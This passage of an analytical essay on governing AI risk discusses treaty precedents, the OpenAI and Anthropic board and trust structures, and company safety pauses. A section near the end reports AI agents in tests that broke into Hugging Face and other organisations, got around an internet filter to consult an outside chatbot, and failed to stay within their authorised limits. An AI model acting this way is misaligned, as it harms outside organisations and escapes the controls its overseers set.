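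The executives and national officials who would hold the votes are also largely missing from the surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but local officials would not negotiate an AI treaty. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find respondents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which methods would best address them. That would help separate beliefs about the risks from views on how to address them, but experts advise governments and do not usually cast the votes.

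Leaders' public statements are a poor substitute for anonymous answers, because leaders have investors, voters or rivals to think of when they speak. In 2023, Altman and other AI leaders signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV. Trump has played down the risk, although most of his voters consider it at least moderate. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans dismissed the industry's warnings as marketing. If company directors and treaty negotiators answered the question about the cancer cure anonymously, we could see whether the people with the most to gain from AI would also accept the most risk.

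## Treaties against dangers that every state faces

Governments have negotiated over shared dangers before, so we can look at what they gave up for safety. In 1946 they discussed putting atomic energy under international control, in 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 2025 they postponed a charge on emissions from ships. Only the ozone treaty succeeded. The United States, the most powerful participant each time, proposed the atomic plan, backed the ozone treaty and opposed the shipping charge.

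### The Baruch Plan

At the end of the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how many people expected any future major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to fear such a war. But the Americans were sending their troops home and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted a bomb of its own.

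In January 1946, the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem. The first detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous atomic plant and mine. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if it collapsed. In effect, the planners were trying to even out the parties' outside options.

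The report left out enforcement. Bernard Baruch, the financier who became chief American negotiator, added punishments for violators, which led to a dispute about the veto. The UN Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could each block its decisions, so any of them could have vetoed its own punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded that no veto protect a state that broke its promises about atomic weapons.

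The Soviet Union saw the veto as protection against a hostile majority. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet negotiators had accepted the commission only on condition that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. The General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were closer to the United States.

Baruch's plan would have taken effect in roughly this order:

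1. The United States tells the other negotiators enough to understand its proposals, and promises more once states ratify a treaty.
2. The new authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, takes over the dangerous plants and starts inspections.
3. The controls work effectively and the punishments are in place.
4. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over what it knows about producing atomic energy.

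The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through after giving up very little.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would pass laws against violations within six months of the start of the agreement, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban, so the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

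Both orders could fail even if both governments preferred a completed plan to an arms race. Suppose, as an invented example, that completion is worth 10 to each. If the Soviet Union opens its mines first and the United States then quits, the Soviet Union loses 8, so it should go first only if it thinks the United States is at least 44% likely to finish. If the United States disarms first and the Soviet Union then refuses inspection, the United States loses 20, so it should go first only if it thinks the Soviet Union is at least 67% likely to finish. If each side thinks the other is 40% likely to finish, neither will go first.

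On 30 December, the commission voted 10-0 to approve a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The other four great powers all voted in favor. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was the commission's.) The vote was a clear victory for Baruch but had no practical effect, because the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, and in June 1948 it was still considering a third (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting*, 1948). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

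### Who was to blame

Kihss called the veto over punishment the only major item the members disagreed on. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could act on majority decisions and, according to United Nations records, agreed that violators should not go unpunished. This evidence might suggest that the two sides had only one clause left to settle before they had a treaty.

But the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Zaidi and Dafoe recount an objection from Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, who pointed out that if any nation broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. The commission's adopted report even noted that a grave violation might give states a right of self-defence. So even if the treaty had kept the veto, the Americans could still have attacked a violator, and the Soviet Union would still have had to fear American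 bombs. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was vital, which left him little room to drop the demand.

Other historians emphasize American reluctance to give up the nuclear monopoly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among American officials that the United States could and should keep it. General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one to two decades to build a bomb, but it took about four years from the end of the war. The Americans therefore seem to have bargained with a much worse outside option than they believed they had.

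There is also good evidence that Stalin would have refused any deal. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference, according to the Department of Energy's history.

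Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. One cause was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Their conclusion seems right, although nobody tested Stalin's resolve by offering him a plan in which the Americans made the first sacrifice.

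The case also shows a weakness in the argument for deciding together. Each government wanted its own country to survive and believed that having the bomb made that more likely. National survival is a parochial objective if one country can pursue it by endangering another. The wish to survive then gives parties a reason to arm, and adding up their interests turns it into a reason to disarm only if they also believe that the joint arrangement will protect them.

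### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which screens out ultraviolet light. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, eye disease and damage to crops, and no country acting alone can keep the ozone layer over its territory intact. In 1987, the parties' own goals were mostly commercial. Chemical companies wanted to protect their sales, and poorer countries such as China and India wanted cheap refrigeration.

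The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty was originally meant to control. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

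The parties could move the deadlines so quickly because an unusual rule lets them speed up cuts in chemicals already on the treaty's list by "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratifications. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, an adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the richer ones. If 150 poorer and 50 richer countries voted, it would need 134 votes, with at least 76 from the poorer group and 26 from the richer one. The poorer countries therefore can't impose cuts on the richer ones by numbers alone, and the United States can't block a cut by itself.

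This double majority dates from 1990. The original treaty required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users the most power. The 1990 change reduced the power of these users, who had the most to give up, but they had agreed to it and the treaty was already in force. Adding a new chemical to the list still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

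The fund that helps poorer countries switch away from CFCs has a similar structure. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its executive committee. If consensus fails, a decision needs ten of the fourteen votes and a majority of each group, so four members of either group can block it, even though the richer countries provide the money. The parties initially set the fund at 160 million dollars over three years, with another 80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. These were side payments to countries with a decent alternative to joining, since they could have kept making CFCs for their own large markets.

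The treaty also made staying out less attractive. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and buying some products containing CFCs from them. Outside countries were exempt if they could show that they were meeting the treaty's limits. A producer could therefore no longer hope to win customers from its competitors by keeping its government out of the treaty.

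The protocol's design may not fully explain its success, because the problem was also unusually cheap to solve. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so its companies already had experience with substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop replacements for other uses within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements as well, so for some of them the protocol meant changing products rather than giving up profit.

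The United States also had a self-interested reason to cut CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans tens of billions of dollars over the following century and save them trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. By these estimates, the United States would have gained even if it had cut its CFCs alone, much like the large country in the alliance example.

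Cheap substitutes and American interests probably explain why the first agreement happened. They explain less well why China and India joined, or why the cuts became so much deeper within five years. The payments, trade measures and adjustment rule probably mattered a good deal to both. The treaty also helped to create the cheap substitutes, because companies invest in replacements when they know governments will ban the original. But knowledge of the damage improved quickly in the same years, so we can't tell how much the adjustment rule achieved alone. The protocol is best seen as evidence that shared governance can speed up and spread a change that the leading parties can already afford.

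### The charge on shipping emissions

Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states, spent years negotiating rules to cut these emissions. Low-lying island states such as Tuvalu are among those most at risk from climate change, while oil exporters have a financial interest in selling fuel.

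In April 2025, members approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework. Ships whose fuel exceeded an emissions limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change. Sixty-three states voted for the draft, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Formal adoption was due that October and required support from two-thirds of the voting states that belonged to the relevant pollution treaty, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. Each state had one vote, but states that together had more than half of the world's shipping tonnage could have blocked the rules after adoption by objecting.

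Before the October meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). It also threatened them with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive. Trump urged members to vote against what he called the "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

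The meeting never voted on the framework. On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, though Offshore Energy (2025) reports that Singapore made the motion and Saudi Arabia forced the vote on it. Greece and Cyprus, both major shipowning countries, abstained while most of the European Union voted to continue, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

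With 106 states voting, adjournment needed a simple majority of 54, but 36 votes against adoption would have been enough to defeat the framework. The 57 states that voted to adjourn could therefore have voted the framework down if they had all opposed it. Delay probably attracted states in the middle because a government that liked the framework but feared American tariffs could vote for more time without rejecting the idea or provoking Washington.

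We can't tell how many votes the threats changed. In April, 63 states approved the draft, and in October, 49 voted to continue, but the two votes were on different questions. Some opponents also had their own reasons. Gulf states and Russia cited the economic cost, and the shipping industry doubted that the IMO could manage such large sums.

In March 2026, the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework survived the spring meeting unchanged. By September, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), observers thought at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system for charging ships. That could have been enough to adopt it.

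Yet the members did not vote in December either. They met in London from 30 November to 4 December but did not hold the special session at which they could have adopted the framework. Instead, they approved an outline for a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two sets of emissions targets with a single set that will split into two at an unspecified date. The outline also lets shipping companies that miss their targets invest in projects to cut emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. That option is based on an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

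The new rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start in 2030. Negotiators will discuss the new text in April 2027 and meet again that October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Carbon Brief warns that even the weaker version might not get enough votes.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that winning at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on guidelines and certification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a reasonable worry, since states have to enforce IMO rules in their own ports and on their own ships. But avoiding a vote also gives a determined minority something close to a veto, which the voting rules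 do not provide. A US State Department spokesman claimed that the United States had prevented the charge, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. The same article notes that the European Union and Britain already have similar rules, so some of the framework's supporters can act without the rest, but at the risk of putting their own shipowners at a disadvantage.

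### What equal votes could not prevent

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Ozone, from 1987 | Shipping emissions, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American position | Proposed the plan | Supported the treaty | Opposed the charge |
| Rule for the main decision | Security Council approval, with five vetoes | Consensus, or a double majority for adjustments | Two-thirds of the treaty's voting members |
| Cost to those who had to change | Giving up a decisive weapon, or the chance to build one | Fairly low, with payments to poorer countries | High for oil exporters, uncertain for shipowners |
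| Result | No agreement | Near-complete phase-out | Two postponements and a weaker draft |

American support was very helpful for the ozone treaty, but in 1946 it won ten votes without producing an agreement, because the Soviet Union could build a bomb by itself. A powerful state's support therefore does not guarantee success when another party has a good alternative to an agreement. American opposition was a serious obstacle to the shipping charge, although the United States had allies and never had to defeat the framework in a vote on its merits.

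Equal votes at the IMO gave small states a say in its meetings but did not protect them from threats made elsewhere. Tuvalu had the same vote as the United States but no comparable way to reward or punish other voters. The IMO's equal votes obscured this difference in power, whereas Intelsat, the satellite consortium, openly reflected American power in its voting shares.

The absence of a veto also mattered less than we might expect, because a majority can bind a reluctant state only while that state would rather accept losing a vote than leave or disobey. Under the Montreal Protocol, no party could veto adjustments, and the rule worked because a party that lost a vote would still have preferred to stay in. Stalin would not have preferred to stay in the United Nations if the Security Council had voted to inspect his laboratories.

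Who received the side payments may also have mattered. The ozone fund paid countries that could otherwise have kept producing CFCs. Most of the shipping money would have gone to cleaner ships and vulnerable countries, which already had reasons to support the charge, and the oil exporters would have got little for accepting it. The investment option in the December outline is closer to what some exporters want. Bargaining theory predicts that a deal will have to offer something to those who can block it, even if it is hard to see why they deserve it.

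We can't estimate how often shared governance succeeds from three selected cases. All three involve the United States and the United Nations, and other cases, such as the treaties on chemical weapons or nuclear testing, might give a different impression. The two environmental dangers build up slowly, so governments have time to correct a weak agreement. The ozone treaty began with a cut of only 50%, but a partial ban would be a bad way to start with a technology that could kill everyone at once.

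Only the atomic case concerned a possible existential danger, and most of that danger came later. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. When Baruch and Gromyko negotiated, atomic weapons could destroy cities but probably not humanity, so their failure to agree doesn't show what governments would do if they believed that everyone's survival was at stake.

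Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies build most of it, and an AI accident is harder to picture than the ruins of Hiroshima. They add that extra nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress becomes less valuable. If they are right, a country that leads in AI would have even more to give up by stopping than the United States did in 1946.

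## Boards and trusts inside AI companies

A company can bring outsiders' interests into its decisions without a treaty by giving control to directors or trustees who have a public mission and no share in the profits. Like the foreign government in the opening example, they would gain little from the risk, but a catastrophe would kill them too. OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies of this kind. At OpenAI, the people responsible for the mission have already clashed with the people whose money and jobs were at stake.

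### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Until 2025, OpenAI was a non-profit whose directors controlled a profit-making subsidiary. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure to protect the technology from market pressure. The directors could dismiss him, and neither investors nor staff could vote the directors out.

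On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

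The board had full legal authority over the company but could not make anyone stay. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled an almost empty company, and the same people would have built much the same AI at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control. If the directors valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, OpenAI with Altman back at 4, and an empty OpenAI at 0, they should have held out only if they thought the staff were at least 40% likely to stay. The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, since the employees' equity would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. But nearly all the staff had made the threat, and Microsoft was a plausible place to go, so they got their way, as the side with a good outside option does in the bargaining models.

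The episode's lesson for safety is less clear. Fortune reports that the board acted partly over safety concerns, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. So we don't know how the staff would have reacted if the directors had shown them evidence that a system was dangerous. Some might well have sided with the board.

Employees can also leave because they want more caution, though this puts much less pressure on a company when they go one at a time. In May 2024 two of OpenAI's safety leaders quit. Time reports that one of them, Jan Leike, who soon moved to Anthropic, complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman acknowledged the criticism, but the departures did not threaten his job.

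There is also a case against giving mission-minded directors so much power. Fortune compares the old OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership. Ben & Jerry's independent board angered several American states enough that they withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, complained that the directors could do whatever they wanted to Unilever and that nobody could easily remove them. This is a fair objection to the arrangement on paper, but at OpenAI most of the directors who used their power were on their way out within a week.

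### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and holds 26% of its equity. Microsoft reported a stake of roughly 27% in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025).

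The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization and set conditions. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Delaware's announcement, *AG Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* (2025), the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

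In the weighted sum, Delaware's condition sets the weight on profit to zero for decisions about safety. That is a stronger protection than adding another party to the vote. But somebody has to decide which questions are about safety, and those people may also be responsible for revenue, since many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation will also have more to give away if the company does well. Aprill still considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit handing out grants with little control over the business.

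OpenAI has kept some of its foundation's directors off the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The committee's power also depends on what happens when it does nothing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. If release required the committee's consent, inaction would block it, much like the licence that lapses unless enough parties renew it.

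Even with these changes, staff can still threaten to leave, which is how they defeated the board in 2023. The non-profit had legal control then too. The state conditions add some protection because they apply to whoever sits on the board. If a revolt replaced the directors again, the new ones would have the same obligations. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI meets these obligations because, as Aprill points out, the company doesn't have to publish much about its governance.

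### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of OpenAI's crisis telling investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it makes a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, responsible for the mission.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) justifies the trust by externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can demand terms that reflect what a deal costs them. Members of the public have no contract with Anthropic, so they can't charge the company for endangering them. The law permits directors of a public benefit corporation to consider these people but doesn't make directors answerable to them. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability.

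Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust began with the right to fill one of five board seats, rising to two and then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four.

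The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, but it cannot order a halt. It can dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the executives. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, has not seen any explicit rule that such a release must go to the board.

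Under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, although in 2023 the company expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic's reason for the provisions was that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. This is sensible for an untried institution, but it also lets the people the trust is meant to restrain remove the restraint if enough of them agree. The exact terms were still secret in October 2026, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, called on the company to publish the trust agreement.

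The same post describes how the trust lost its majority without anyone voting to weaken it. One of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, with the chief executive casting the deciding vote in a tie. During those months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei on a release if the two other directors not chosen by the trust had backed him.

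### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, divides money and votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
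| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election of most directors | No |

The trust elects some directors, and the general vote, which the founders now control, elects the rest. New investors have almost no say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Their votes matter only if no majority of the founders agrees, in which case the founders' share of the vote follows the public vote. The founders lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining at the company. Directors will then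 serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so replacing the whole board will take longer.

The listing protects the company from impatient investors by giving its founders more power. Whether this protects the public depends on how cautious the founders are. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive. But each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a founder who kept the pledge would still hold about $4 billion in shares.

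The trust's majority of four seats out of seven may also be weaker than it looks, because the founders have something close to a veto over it. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors directly but only nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. The founders will probably control the committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. If the trust and the committee disagree about a candidate, the seat could stay empty, and the board would again have three directors on each side.

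Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised informally in 2023 by threatening to quit. They could use it to protect safety if the trust neglected it, but also to protect the value of their equity if the trust's caution threatened it.

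Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The original five included Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation and now sits on OpenAI's foundation board. A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure from powerful people, but trustees who can't judge the evidence themselves will depend on the company to tell them when they need to resist it.

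Outside experts say Anthropic's public mission leaves plenty of room for interpretation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain what Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, can do. Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things, but they could also have taken the money, since benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

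Holding back a model could become very costly for Anthropic. The company has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the sale. That is almost twice the first year's commitments, so it could afford to hold back a model for several months, but it could not meet all its commitments without selling much more AI. Anthropic warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but these commitments give every director a reason to want to avoid that.

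### A promise to pause

Anthropic had also tried to bind itself with a written policy. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to pause training of more powerful models if the necessary safeguards had not kept up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a longtime critic whom employees told more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens safely.

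Anthropic was able to loosen its own safety policy, and did so in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

The argument for the revision is reasonable, and it is the same as the one for Anthropic's "calculated bet". If a less cautious rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, a careful company that stops alone may do little for safety and would lose its influence.

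But the condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when a pause would be most useful. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that teams will cut the most corners then. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would ever pause, and none would in a close race. A promise to pause if the main rivals also pause would protect a company from falling behind just as well, and it would allow all of them to stop together. The rule also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, although it can't see what its competitors have yet to release.

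### What the companies stopped on their own

The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the revision *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but within six months both companies had voluntarily paused some of their work.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The research organisation METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

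Both companies then halted some of their reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| Company | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From September, with no end date |
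| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |

OpenAI describes the August halts in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September halt came after an agent got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the halt to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

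Each company announced these halts as its own decision, and it isn't publicly clear who inside made them. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust may have insisted, or management may have acted unprompted, so we can't count the halts as successes for either body. The incidents do show a gap in OpenAI's arrangements. The committee's most explicit power is to stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

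The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. The two companies compete fiercely, yet each gave up weeks of some of its most valuable work without any agreement. They could do so partly because the halts were short and narrow. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released a new model the day after it described its pause.

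The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits, new regulation and losing customers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. When an accident hurts the company that caused it, the company doesn't need outsiders involved in its decisions to take it seriously. Extinction is different, because nearly all of the loss would fall on people outside the company and nobody could sue afterwards. A company's restraint after a break-in is therefore weak evidence that it would show as much restraint if its work had a small chance of killing everyone.

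Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, and once the most optimistic developer restarts, the others will feel pressure to follow. A shared standard for restarting would help even if every company had been willing to stop.

Amodei thinks the world needs much more time than these halts provided. In his September essay, which Moran quotes, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow the general pace only if the whole industry does.

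On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is consistent with the filing as long as Anthropic is confident in its own models. If it has doubts about a model while a rival is catching up, the promise requires it to wait, but the February policy allows it to proceed. The trust could then hold him to the promise only by persuading enough directors or replacing them.

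## Agreements among AI developers and governments

A board or trust can slow down only its own company. In 2025 and 2026, developers and governments tried four ways to restrain several companies or countries at once: a European code of practice, appeals by developers for a joint slowdown, an accord that six companies signed at the White House, and talks between the United States and China.

### The European code of practice

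The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society. The Act gives little detail about these duties, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to comply.

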